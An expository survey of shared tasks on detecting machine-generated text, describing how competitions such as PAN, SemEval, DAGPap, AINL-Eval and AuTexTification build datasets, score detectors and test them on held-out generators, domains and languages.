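# Shared tasks on detecting machine-generated text across languages and in essays, scientific papers and news

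## How a detection competition works and how it is scored

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by doing this over and over. Researchers call the model that wrote a text its generator, and software that tries to recognise machine-generated text a detector. Developers often advertise accuracies of 99% or more for their detectors. These figures are hard to compare because researchers usually test a new detector on texts they generated themselves, as Dugan, Hwang and colleagues observed in *RAID* (2024).

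A shared task is an open competition in which the organisers publish training data, keep a test set back, and score every team's system on it with the same measure. PAN, a workshop series on writing style and text forensics, has run such competitions since 2007, with 82 of them up to 2026, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026).

### From human texts to a ranking

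Organisers begin with texts they can be sure people wrote, which increasingly means old texts. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes PAN's first detection task, which used 1,359 news articles from 2021 because that year predates GPT-3.5, the model on which ChatGPT first ran. With old texts, a detector may learn to recognise the age of the prose instead of whether a person wrote it. The 2025 edition used nineteenth-century novels, and its organisers reduced this risk by asking the generators to imitate the novelists.

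The organisers then generate machine counterparts to the human texts. The simplest method is to give a generator the title of a human text and ask for a matching text, which is how Dugan and colleagues produced abstracts of scientific papers. In 2024, PAN's organisers first had GPT-4 Turbo reduce each news article to ten bullet points and note its type, audience, political stance and quoted spokespeople. Other models then wrote a new article from those notes, each in the role of a journalist at the original outlet. The human and machine versions shared a subject and a purpose, so a detector could not succeed by telling topics apart.

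The raw output still contains giveaways. Bevendorff and colleagues removed chatty openings, unfilled placeholders for names, and lists of quotations that several models had added to the end of an article. They also shortened the human articles, which were generally longer, to match the machine ones. As a check, they entered their own detector, which compared only text length. If such a detector does well, the dataset is flawed and every other score on it is suspect.

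The organisers then divide the material into a labelled training set, a development set on which teams tune their systems, and a test set. SemEval-2024 Task 8 (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) was part of a yearly series of competitions in language processing. In its development phase, the organisers withheld the development labels but let teams submit answers as often as they liked to a live leaderboard. With unlimited attempts, a team can adapt its system to the development set by trial and error, so scores from this phase run high.

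In the blind test that follows, SemEval's teams had about three weeks to label the test texts. They received no feedback, and only their last submission counted. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor task at COLING 2025, a conference on computational linguistics. It had a development phase from 27 August to 29 October 2024 and a six-day test phase with a limited number of attempts. PAN collects the teams' software instead of their answers. Teams upload a container, a package holding the program and everything it needs, to a platform called TIRA, which runs it on the hidden texts without internet access. The rules in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) also require the program to judge each text in isolation, so it cannot, for example, compare the test texts with one another and sort them into two groups.

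Competitions also differ in whether teams may train on outside data, which affects how to read a result. The COLING organisers forbade it. PAN allowed any outside data, so a team may have trained on text from a generator missing from PAN's own training data.

Finally, the organisers rank the teams, often publish the test labels, and write an overview. They also run baselines, simple systems that give the teams a score to beat. Some teams describe their methods in system papers, but many don't, which leaves no public account of how they reached their scores. More than 120 teams entered the largest track at SemEval-2024 Task 8, but the whole task yielded 54 system papers.

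### Why essays, papers and news

Student essays, scientific papers and news recur in these competitions because readers of all three rely on a person having done the thinking or checked the facts. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) lists misuses in each: assignments that students hand to a chatbot, generated passages in academic articles, and fake news. It also cites an estimate that more than 60,000 scientific papers in one year showed signs of machine generation. Wrong verdicts also do harm. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that commercial detectors marked as machine-generated between 48% and 76% of essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL English test. In science, even a correct verdict can be hard to act on because several major conferences now permit some generated text.

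### Three kinds of detector

Most teams enter a classifier made by fine-tuning a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. They take a model that has already learned general patterns of language, such as RoBERTa for English or its multilingual relative XLM-R, add an output layer with two classes, and continue training on texts labelled human or machine. The COLING organisers built their baselines this way, with three passes over the training data. Such detectors do well on texts that resemble their training set, but they also overfit, as Wang and colleagues noted in their SemEval overview. They pick up quirks of the generators and sources they were trained on, which other texts may not share.

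A much older kind of detector works from counts of words or characters. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives each word or short sequence a number that rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of texts that contain it. Each text becomes a row of numbers, and a support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the human rows from the machine rows with the widest margin. PAN's 2025 baseline used only 1,000 such features, each a sequence of one to four units, but Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted it among the state-of-the-art methods in the next *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*.

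Zero-shot detectors need no labelled examples for training. Most of them measure how predictable a text is to an existing language model, and the usual measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Generators usually produce probable tokens, so their texts tend to have lower perplexity than human-written texts.

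Perplexity alone fails to identify machine-generated text when the subject is odd. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. That combination of words is improbable without the prompt, so the passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text.

The Binoculars detector divides a text's log-perplexity under one model by its log-cross-perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a second, closely related model's next-token predictions are to the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio barely changes. But a human writer's choices raise the first number more than the second, so a low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

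DetectGPT, another zero-shot method, relies on the observation that machine-generated text sits near a local peak of probability, so small changes to its wording lower its probability more consistently than they do for human text. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the repeated rewriting of the text with a faster sampling step. Researchers still use these methods for comparison. *SPADE*, a detection paper of November 2026, ran both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with newer scoring models from the Llama and Qwen families, as its appendix describes.

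A zero-shot detector still needs a threshold, the score that separates texts it labels human from those it labels machine-generated. Hans and colleagues chose theirs so that the detector would rarely label human writing as machine-generated. In 2025, PAN's organisers retuned it for high accuracy on their own labelled validation texts. The two versions have the same name and formula, but their error rates can differ a great deal.

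### Counting right and wrong answers

All the common measures start from four counts. PAN's task page for 2026 prints a sample result for 3,589 texts:

| | Detector's answer: human | Detector's answer: machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1,211 | 66 |
| Machine-generated | 27 | 2,285 |

The measures below treat "machine" as the positive class, the thing the detector is looking for.

| Measure | Definition | In the sample |
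|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts with the right answer | 0.974 |
| Precision | Of the texts called machine-generated, the share that are | 0.972 |
| Recall, or detection rate | Of the machine-generated texts, the share that the detector caught | 0.988 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.980 |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 for "machine" and the F1 for "human" | 0.972 |
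| False positive rate | Share of human-written texts wrongly called machine-generated | 5.2% |
| False negative rate | Share of machine-generated texts wrongly called human-written | 1.2% |

This detector wrongly flagged about one human text in nineteen, yet its F1 was 0.98. The F1 is still high because machine texts outnumber human ones in the sample. A detector that labelled every text as machine-generated would reach an F1 of 0.78 on the same texts. Its macro-F1 would be 0.39, because its F1 on the human class would be zero. Many organisers prefer macro-F1 for this reason.

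Most detectors produce a score, and the four counts depend on where the threshold is set. ROC-AUC avoids this dependence by measuring the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But many of the thresholds it includes would be unacceptable to any school or journal because they wrongly flag too many people. Hans and colleagues found that ROC-AUC often had no correlation with the detection rate at false positive rates below 1%.

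The alternative is to fix the false positive rate and compare detection rates. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the human texts in their benchmark, and reported the share of machine texts that each detector flagged. Hans and colleagues used 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, the lowest rate they had the computing power to evaluate properly.

Fixing the false positive rate matters because detectors' rates differ widely at default thresholds. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces the rates that RAID's creators measured at a threshold of 0.5: 23.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 99.3% for the older detector GLTR, and zero for Binoculars. Differences between detectors' scores at default settings would therefore mostly reflect the choice of threshold. However, a fixed rate of 5% holds only for the human texts used to tune the threshold. On a different kind of human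 writing, the same threshold may flag a far larger share of texts, or a smaller one.

Some competitions let a detector decline to answer. At PAN a score of exactly 0.5 means "undecided", and the measure that takes account of it is C@1, which Peñas and Rodrigo introduced in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (2011). PAN's *Authorship Verification 2014* (2014) gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{C@1}=\frac{1}{n}\left(n_c+n_u\cdot\frac{n_c}{n}\right)$$

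where $n$ is the number of texts, $n_c$ the number of correct answers and $n_u$ the number left undecided. Suppose that of 100 texts a detector gets 80 right and 10 wrong and leaves 10 undecided. Each undecided text earns a credit of 80/100, so C@1 is (80 + 10 × 0.80)/100 = 0.88. Had the detector tossed a coin for those ten, it could have expected five more right answers and a score of 0.85. Leaving a text open thus pays when the chance of a right answer is below roughly 80%. PAN's later pages describe the credit as the average accuracy on the remaining cases, which here would be 80/90; the formula divides by all 100 texts. If a detector answers every question, C@1 is the same as accuracy.

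PAN's ranking averages five measures: ROC-AUC, C@1, F1, F0.5u and the complement of the Brier score. The last is one minus the average squared distance between the detector's score and the truth (0 for human, 1 for machine), so it penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. F0.5u is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision and counts undecided texts as missed machine texts. The organisers compute the average separately for each part of the test set and give every part equal weight, regardless of size. In 2025 they also reported false positive and false negative rates, but these did not affect the ranking.

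### What a test can hold out

The same measure can mean very different things depending on how the organisers chose the test texts. The easiest choice is a random split. For COLING 2025, Wang and colleagues merged three large datasets, removed repeated texts and divided the rest at random, 70% for training and 30% for development. Both parts therefore contain the same generators, text types and languages. A high score on such a split means that the detector can recognise more texts of the kinds it was trained on. To learn anything beyond that, organisers have to keep something out of the training data on purpose, and there are four common choices.

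First, the test may include text from a generator that is absent from the training data. SemEval's organisers put GPT-4 texts only in the English test set, and PAN's did the same with OpenAI's o1 in 2025. New models appear every few months, so every detector in real use eventually receives text from a model it wasn't trained on.

Organisers can also hold out a domain, meaning a type or source of text. AuTexTification, a 2023 competition on English and Spanish, trained systems on three domains and tested them on two others, according to ODESIA's *AuTexTification*. A new domain changes the human texts as well as the machine-generated ones, so it can raise the false positive rate, which a new generator alone cannot do if the human texts and the threshold stay the same.

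A language left out of the training data is harder to handle. SemEval added Italian to its multilingual test without warning. Word counts learned from other languages are of little obvious use in a new language, and most teams rely on a multilingual model to apply what it learned from the training languages.

The last is obfuscation, which means changing a text, or how it is produced, to make its origin harder to recognise. PAN's organisers swapped 15% of the characters for look-alikes from other alphabets in one 2024 variant, and cut texts to 35 words in another. In 2025 they prompted generators to write like a seven-year-old. Participants in PAN's partner lab, ELOQUENT, compete to produce machine texts that PAN's detectors fail to identify.

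A test often holds out several of these at once. SemEval's English test combined a new generator with a new domain, student essays, so a fall in overall accuracy could come from either. Organisers can separate the causes only if they report scores for parts of the test in which one thing changes at a time. The combined effect can be large. The COLING organisers' English baseline had an accuracy of 96.2% on the random split and 74.9% on a test set from other sources. Similarly, Gritsai and colleagues report that detectors scored up to 99.9% in competitions but did noticeably worse on texts from outside them, and suspect that some of the competition data was too easy.

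### The competitions, 2022 to 2026

Gritsai and colleagues list most of the competitions up to COLING 2025. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detection in Russian, cites a later one, AINL-Eval.

- 2022: DAGPap22, on excerpts from scientific papers; RuATD, on Russian texts of many kinds.
- 2023: AuTexTification, on English and Spanish; ALTA, an Australasian series, on GPT-generated text, with a second round in 2024.
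- 2023–2024: the competition on student essays at Kaggle, a platform for data science contests.
- 2024: SemEval-2024 Task 8, on English and other languages; IberAuTexTification, on six languages from Basque to Portuguese; PAN's first Voight-Kampff task.
- 2025: three tasks at COLING, namely the multilingual task, the Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge and the RAID task; AINL-Eval, on Russian scientific abstracts; PAN's second Voight-Kampff task.
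- 2025–2026: M-DAIGT, AraGenEval and AbjadGenEval, all with news articles among their texts.
- 2026: PAN's third Voight-Kampff task, with software due on 7 May.

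## Scientific papers and abstracts: DAGPap and AINL-Eval

Software was producing fake scientific papers well before ChatGPT. SCIgen, a program that assembles nonsense computer science papers, once generated the talks for a whole conference workshop. Later, Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues found traces of GPT-2, an early language model, in published articles. They also found "tortured phrases", the odd wordings that result when paraphrasing software swaps technical terms for near-synonyms. Partly in response, the publisher Elsevier and Cyril Labbé of Université Grenoble Alpes organised DAGPap22. *Overview of the DagPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2022) describes the task, in which teams labelled excerpts from scientific papers as human-written or machine-generated.

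### DAGPap22: nine sources, all of them in training

The excerpts came from nine sources. The table lists them with the accuracy of the organisers' simplest baseline, a logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts.

| Source of the excerpts | Label | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | Human | 57.4% |
| Earlier articles in *Microprocessors and Microsystems* | Human | 57.3% |
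| Retracted articles from the same journal | Machine | 97.0% |
| Development-goal abstracts, summarised by a model | Machine | 100% |
| Journal abstracts, summarised by the same model | Machine | 99.9% |
| Development-goal abstracts, reworded by the paraphrasing tool Spinbot | Machine | 98.9% |
| GPT-3 text from the first sentence of an abstract | Machine | 95.5% |
| GPT-Neo text from the first sentence of a journal abstract | Machine | 87.3% |
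| GPT-Neo text from the first sentence of a development-goal abstract | Machine | 74.0% |

The organisers knew how only some of the texts labelled "machine" were produced. They strongly suspected that the retracted articles were generated but had no record of who or what wrote them, and they defined "fake" as "probably generated".

About 69% of the excerpts were labelled machine-generated. The organisers pooled the sources and split them at random, with 5,327 excerpts for training and 21,310 for testing. They deliberately kept the training set small, but all nine sources appeared in both parts.

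Fourteen teams made 180 submissions. Eleven teams beat the word-count baseline, which had an F1 of 82%, and five beat a fine-tuned SciBERT (a language model trained on scientific papers), which scored 98.3%. The two teams that published papers in the workshop proceedings both scored above 99%. One combined three fine-tuned transformers. The winner, led by Domenic Rosati of the company scite, used DeBERTa v3, a later model related to RoBERTa, and reached 99.6%.

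Some of the machine text was easy to recognise. Most of the summaries opened with a stock phrase such as "This paper is focused on", and Spinbot produced tortured phrases that were detectable even with word counts. Length was also a clue, as Gritsai and colleagues reported an average of 799 characters for machine excerpts and 1,180 for human ones.

Most of the baseline's errors were human excerpts flagged as machine-generated. It misclassified about 43% of the human excerpts, which the organisers attribute to the surplus of machine text in the training data. This imbalance can't be seen from the F1 of 82%. The overview doesn't break down the winning systems' errors in this way, though a system scoring above 99% makes few errors of any kind.

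DAGPap22 also shows how much a ranking of detectors can depend on the generators. Gritsai and colleagues ran three detectors on 1,000 of its excerpts, half of them machine-generated. A fine-tuned multilingual DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.968, Fast-DetectGPT 0.562 and Binoculars 0.333. If the last figure is a macro-F1, a detector would get the same score by giving every excerpt the same label. Binoculars probably did badly because it flags unusually predictable text, while Spinbot and a small GPT-Neo model often produce strange wording.

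Kashnitsky and colleagues considered the problem unsolved despite the winning scores. They expected any detector to fail on text from a new model absent from its training data, and gave GPT-4, then unreleased, as an example. They concluded that Elsevier could not yet rely on such detectors in production.

### SynSciPass: the winning model on other scientific text

The winner, Rosati (2022), provided much of the evidence for that caution in *SynSciPass*, where the 99.6% detector did badly on two other collections of scientific text.

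The first was SynSciPass itself, a dataset that Rosati built from passages of two to ten sentences in arXiv and PubMed papers. It has 110,474 passages, of which 90.5% are human-written, because machine-generated papers are rare among real submissions. Eleven tools produced the rest, roughly 1,000 passages each. Five generate new text: BLOOM (a large open multilingual model), three versions of GPT-2, and SCIgen. Three are paraphrasers, including Spinbot, and three are translation systems, including Google Translate. For BLOOM and GPT-2, Rosati supplied the first sentence of a real passage, let the model continue, and deleted the supplied sentence. The translation systems translated human passages into another language and back into English.

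The DAGPap22 detector's F1 fell from 99.6% to 31.4% on this dataset, partly because the mix of texts is different. When only one passage in ten is machine-generated, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms relative to correct detections. With the same error rates, the detector in PAN's sample result would drop from an F1 of 0.98 to about 0.80 on Rosati's mix. That effect is too small to explain the DAGPap22 detector's whole fall, so it must also have made many more errors on the new texts.

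The second collection tested machine translation, which a scientist who writes in Spanish might legitimately use to submit a paper in English. Scielo is a database of scientific articles, many of which exist in both languages. Rosati took 1,000 pairs of matching passages from it, kept the English versions as human text, and used Google Translate to turn the Spanish versions into English as machine text. DAGPap22's organisers had tried back-translated text but left it out because it looked almost identical to the originals.

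| Training data for the detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGPap22 | 52.0% | 49.6% | 54.6% |
| SynSciPass | 65.6% | 50.2% | 94.5% |
| Translations from SynSciPass only | 66.5% | 50.0% | 99.1% |

The DAGPap22 detector performed at chance level. It flagged 55% of the translated passages and, judging by its precision, about the same share of the human ones.

The precision figures do not support Rosati's view that the higher F1 in the other two rows reflects a gain in robustness, even one too small for safe use. Half of the passages were human-written, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The SynSciPass detector came close to flagging everything, as its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 94% of the human passages. Training on translations made the detector more likely to flag Scielo text in general,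 but did not help it tell the two versions apart.

Rosati also tested the effect of leaving a generator out of the training data. Removing a GPT-2 model tuned on arXiv papers did not change the F1 on that model's text (97.9%), because two other versions of GPT-2 remained. Removing BLOOM, the only model of its family, cut the F1 on BLOOM's text from 96.3% to 28.0%. This result is cleaner than the other two because only one thing changed, but it rests on a single held-out family and about 1,000 passages. It suggests that the difficulty of detecting an unseen generator's text depends heavily on whether the training data includes text from a closely related model.

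As a remedy, Rosati proposed identifying what kind of tool produced a passage rather than whether a machine did. An editor might accept translation, look more closely at paraphrase in case it hides plagiarism, and question a passage that a model wrote from scratch. On held-out SynSciPass passages, a detector with four labels achieved F1 scores of 97.4% for generated text, 96.9% for paraphrase, 96.2% for translation and 99.8% for human text. However, Rosati had discarded every machine passage that was more than 10% similar to its original, so the data largely lacked the light rewording that many authors use these tools for.

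### DAGPap24: marking passages within a text

The 2024 edition no longer assumed that an excerpt has a single origin. Andreev and Shirnin (2024), in *Papilusion at DAGPap24*, describe the new task as token classification. The detector labels each token, and neighbouring tokens with the same label form a passage, which can start and end anywhere in the excerpt. Andreev and Shirnin used an ensemble of language models, each fine-tuned separately to label tokens.

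*Multi-head Span-based Detector for AI-generated Fragments in Scientific Papers* (2024), by another participating team, lists four labels: human text, text from ChatGPT, text with synonyms substituted by the NLTK toolkit, and text from an unnamed summarisation model. Labelling fragments is more useful to an editor than a verdict on a whole manuscript, because it shows which sentences are in doubt. It also brought the competition closer to mixed authorship. But substituting words from a dictionary is a cruder change than a chatbot makes when an author asks it to improve a paragraph, so success on the synonym label is weak evidence that a detector can recognise a chatbot's edits.

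Both DAGPap editions are now mainly of historical interest, because neither tested detectors on text from the models researchers use today. The 2022 edition used summarisers, paraphrasers and early GPT models, and the 2024 edition added ChatGPT.

### RuATD 2022: short Russian texts

The first competition on Russian was more general. Shamardina, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the The RuATD Shared Task 2022 on Artificial Text Detection*, collected human texts from six domains, including news, social media, diaries and government strategy documents. They used 13 models to translate, paraphrase, simplify, summarise or freely generate Russian text. The training, development and test sets had the same balance of models, tasks and domains, so here too the organisers kept none of these only for testing. The best of 30 systems distinguished human from machine text with 83.0% accuracy,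 against 79.7% for a BERT baseline, 64.2% for word counts and about 66% for crowdworkers. In a second track, which also required teams to name the model, the best accuracy was 65.0%.

Shamardina and colleagues attribute the modest scores to the shortness of the texts. The average text had only about 31 words, and the top systems exceeded 95% on texts of more than 23 words. But length in this dataset also depends on how the text was produced. The organisers kept translations and paraphrases of 5 to 25 tokens and freely generated texts of 85 to 400, so the longer texts also had the least human wording. Later Russian data suggests that the method of production matters. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites results from CoAT, a corpus of 246,000 texts, in which detectors reached 99% accuracy on free generation and only 62.1% on machine translation.

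### AINL-Eval 2025: new fields and new models

AINL-Eval 2025 also used scientific text, but unlike DAGPap22 it deliberately included unfamiliar material in its test. Batura, Bruches and colleagues (2025), in *AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task*, took human-written abstracts from Russian journals in 12 fields and had five language models write counterparts. The dataset has 52,305 abstracts in all.

Every model received the same prompt, which gave the title and keywords of a real paper and asked for an abstract that did not open with the Russian for "In this article". The organisers then removed leftover prefixes and unsuitable output. Because the models still favoured certain openings, the organisers also used rules to change only the beginnings of the abstracts.

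| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 35,158 | 10,978 | 6,169 |
| New generators | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | GigaChat-Lite | DeepSeek-V3 |
| New fields | Ten, from mathematics to law | None | Economics, biology |

Ten teams took part in the development phase and five in the test phase, with 159 submissions in total. Teams could submit as often as they liked during development, but in the test phase they had one week and the rules allowed them five attempts.

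| System | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Winner: GigaCheck, based on Mistral-7B | 91.22% | 86.35% |
| Second: YandexGPT 8B in development; word counts and Binoculars scores in the test | 86.96% | 84.62% |
| Third in the test: method not described | 81.64% | 81.59% |
| Baseline: logistic regression on TF-IDF | 80.81% | 81.05% |
| Baseline: BERT | 79.03% | Not reported |

The winning team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, using the method of *GigaCheck* (2024). The model has two output layers that share an internal representation of the text. One classifies the text as human or machine-written, and the other identifies the generator. The team trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones. They also weighted the training errors so that common classes would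 not dominate.

It is hard to tell from these accuracies how often systems correctly distinguished human from machine text. The stated task was to name the exact source, so a system that attributed a Gemma abstract to Llama made an error even though it had recognised machine text. Batura and colleagues do not explain which answer counted as correct for DeepSeek, a label absent from the training data. They do report that the labels were equally common within each set, so a system that knew only the four training labels (human and three models) could have scored at most 80% on the test. Yet the word-count baseline scored 81.05%, so the scoring presumably accepted some general answer, such as "another machine".

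The winner's score fell from 91.22% in development to 86.35% in the test, but the design can't show that the new fields and new model caused the drop. The development set already contained an unseen generator, GigaChat-Lite, so both scores involve an unfamiliar model. The test also introduced the new fields and DeepSeek together, so their effects can't be separated. The winner had made 29 scored submissions during development and only three in the test, so some of the drop may come from tuning to the development set. The word-count baseline's score should also have fallen if the test had been harder for every kind of detector, but it did not.

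The winner's lead over word counts shrank from 10.4 percentage points to 5.3. The second-placed team's best system in development was a fine-tuned YandexGPT, but in the test a combination of simple word counts and Binoculars scores from two small models did better. Both results suggest that part of what the large fine-tuned models had learned applied only to familiar sources.

The organisers did not publish scores by generator and field, which would have settled much of this. The nearest substitute is *Detection of Human Edits in Russian Scientific Machine-Generated Texts* (Malykh and Dorosh, 2026), a later study of the same abstracts co-written by one of the organisers. Its task is different, because it involves finding the words that someone has changed in a machine-generated abstract. The study reports the scores for DeepSeek separately.

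| Detector | F1, test set | F1, DeepSeek abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| ruRoBERTa-large with a CRF layer | 98.2% | 53.3% |
| ruRoBERTa-large without it | 93.9% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, shown three examples | 85.4% | 76.4% |

A conditional random field (CRF) is an extra layer that scores how likely one label is to follow another, which helps a detector find where an edit starts and ends. The detector with a CRF had the best result on the full test set but one of the worst on the new generator, DeepSeek, where it lost 45 points.

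On this task, unfamiliar fields caused much less difficulty than an unfamiliar model. The F1 was 99.0% in economics and 97.3% in biology, both absent from training, and lowest in mathematics (93.8%) and computing (94.3%), both present. It would be rash to apply these scores to AINL-Eval's own task. Only about 1% of the words were edits, and Malykh and Dorosh do not say who made them or under what instructions. If the edits include the openings that the organisers had changed by rule, a detector could score highly by learning a short list of substitutions.

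### Abstracts written from a title and keywords

AINL-Eval's models wrote abstracts from only a title and some keywords, so they could not report what the researchers did and found, as a real abstract does. The difference shows in the training set, where human abstracts averaged 126 words and the models' averages ranged from about 50 for GigaChat-Lite to 86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Human authors also used about ten times as many digits. PAN's organisers shortened human news articles to match the generated ones, but AINL-Eval's did not do this with abstracts, and they did not enter a detector that used only length. Some of the detectors' accuracy may therefore come from recognising short texts with few numbers.

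An author who wanted help with an abstract would normally give the model the paper, or at least the results. The abstract would then contain sample sizes, measurements and the author's own terms, which would weaken both clues. Batura and colleagues acknowledge that more input could have produced better abstracts.

The single prompt is another limitation. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* had the same models write Russian texts for the same 45 tasks under different instructions, ranging from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Switching from the neutral specification to this request shifted the scores of all four detection methods in the study. Three methods rated the texts as less machine-like, while the fourth, a language model acting as judge, rated them as more machine-like. A detector exposed only to abstracts from one fixed prompt may therefore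 behave differently on abstracts generated with users' own prompts.

The largest omission is human text that a model has edited. Apart from the organisers' clean-up, each AINL-Eval abstract was written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Batura and colleagues call editing the most general case in practice. Researchers draft an abstract and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar or shorten it, and those who write in a second language have the most reason to do so. The findings are theirs, and most of the wording may be too. If a detector can only label text as human or machine, neither label is right for such an abstract. Organisers who wanted to include these texts would first have to decide how much rewording turns a human abstract into a machine one.

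DAGPap22 and AINL-Eval give no direct evidence on how their winning systems would treat these authors. The closest evidence is Rosati's Scielo test, in which the ideas and original wording were human and only the English came from a machine. The detectors could not separate the two versions. For the reverse case, in which a person edits machine text, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study of 6,500 such texts where experts' edits made detection harder.

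The tasks also lack full papers. DAGPap22 used excerpts and AINL-Eval used abstracts, while a manuscript also has methods, tables, formulas and references, and a model may have written only one section of it. Longer text gives a detector more evidence, but a single verdict on 20 pages would not reveal one generated paragraph. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2023 system by Gritsay and colleagues that found generated fragments in Russian scientific documents with an F1 of 96.8%, compared with 82.5% in English. The system was trained on several domains and on paraphrased text, but its developers still doubted that one detector could work for all fields and languages.

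AINL-Eval ranked systems by accuracy alone, so its results do not show the winner's false positive rate, the share of human abstracts it attributed to a model. For a journal, this is the most important missing number. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reviewed 73 studies and found no estimate of false positives for both formal and translated Russian prose, though its search relied mostly on English keywords and may have missed work in Russian journals.

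## AuTexTification: testing on text types kept out of training

Unlike AINL-Eval, AuTexTification changed only the type of text between training and test. It was part of IberLEF 2023, an evaluation campaign for the languages of the Iberian peninsula, and covered English and Spanish. According to *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023), 114 teams signed up and 36 of them submitted 175 sets of answers.

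The competition had two subtasks in each language. In detection, teams labelled texts as human-written or machine-generated. In attribution, they received only machine-generated texts and had to name the model that produced each one. Only the detection subtask tested systems on text types kept out of training.

| | Detection | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Text types in training | Tweets, how-to articles, legal documents | All five |
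| Text types in the test | Reviews, news | All five |
| English texts | 33,845 for training, 21,832 for the test | 28,021, split 80/20 at random |
| Spanish texts | 32,062 for training, 20,129 for the test | 27,417, split 80/20 at random |
| Teams, English and Spanish | 36 and 23 | 19 and 14 |

Six models generated the machine texts for both the training and test sets. Three were versions of BLOOM with 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters, and the other three were the GPT-3 models babbage, curie and the much larger text-davinci-003. The organisers did not yet have access to the models behind ChatGPT when they compiled the data.

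The organisers made each matched pair by cutting a human text in two and giving the opening to a generator. The generator's continuation became the machine sample, and the writer's own continuation became the human one. For some sources they added a short lead-in, for example to make clear that the text was a hotel review and not a car review. They then cut the longer continuation to the length of the shorter, which removed the length clue that DAGPap22 and AINL-Eval had left in. They capped the output at 20 tokens for tweets, 70 for reviews and 100 for everything else, so a "news article" in this competition is about a paragraph long.

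### Detection scores on reviews and news

| System | Macro-F1, English | Macro-F1, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Winner in both languages: TALN-UPF | 80.9% | 70.8% |
| Second-placed team | 74.1% | 70.6% |
| Baseline: word and character counts | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| Baseline: fine-tuned transformer | 57.1% | 68.5% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The English transformer baseline was DeBERTa v3, the same model Rosati used to win DAGPap22 with a score of 99.6%. On text types absent from its training data, the baseline scored only seven points above guessing.

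Most systems caught most of the machine-generated texts but also flagged many human ones, and they did worse on news than on reviews. The average macro-F1 of all systems on news was below that of random guessing in both languages. Sarvazyan and colleagues show these patterns in charts but do not give each team's false positive rate, so it is unclear how many human news texts the winner flagged.

People found news hard too. The organisers asked five men to judge 40 texts in each language. Most scored close to chance overall and below chance on news, and the two who had built the dataset did no better than the others. This is weak evidence about human ability in general, because there were only 20 news texts per language and BLOOM generated all the machine-written ones.

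In *I've Seen Things You Machines Wouldn't Believe*, Przybyła, Duran-Silva and Egea-Gómez describe the winning system, which came from a team at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. The system runs each text through four versions of GPT-2. At every token it records the probabilities of the actual token and the most likely token, along with the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was. It passes the whole sequence of values to a small recurrent network that reads it in both directions, whereas perplexity would average such values into one number. The submitted version, Hybrid+, also used a fine-tuned RoBERTa, word frequencies and marks from a grammar checker.

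TALN-UPF was also the only team to prepare for unfamiliar material. During development, it sorted the training texts by topic and validated its system on topics it had left out of training. The other teams chose their systems based on performance on familiar kinds of text.

### Rerunning the winning system

Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, tried to reproduce the winning team's scores. They ran the team's released code and also rebuilt the system from its published description.

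Neither was an exact repeat. The Spanish GPT-2 models had gone offline, so Skurla and colleagues substituted two others. The paper described a random split into training and validation texts, but the code split them by topic. Skurla and colleagues added the paper's rule for deciding when to stop training, which was missing from the code. They also reconstructed some of the linguistic features, which had neither code nor a full list.

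| Version of the system (macro-F1, detection) | Original paper | Released code | Rebuilt system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Hybrid+ | 81.0% | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| English, predictability only | Not reported | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| English, RoBERTa only | Not reported | 58.4% | 56.4% |
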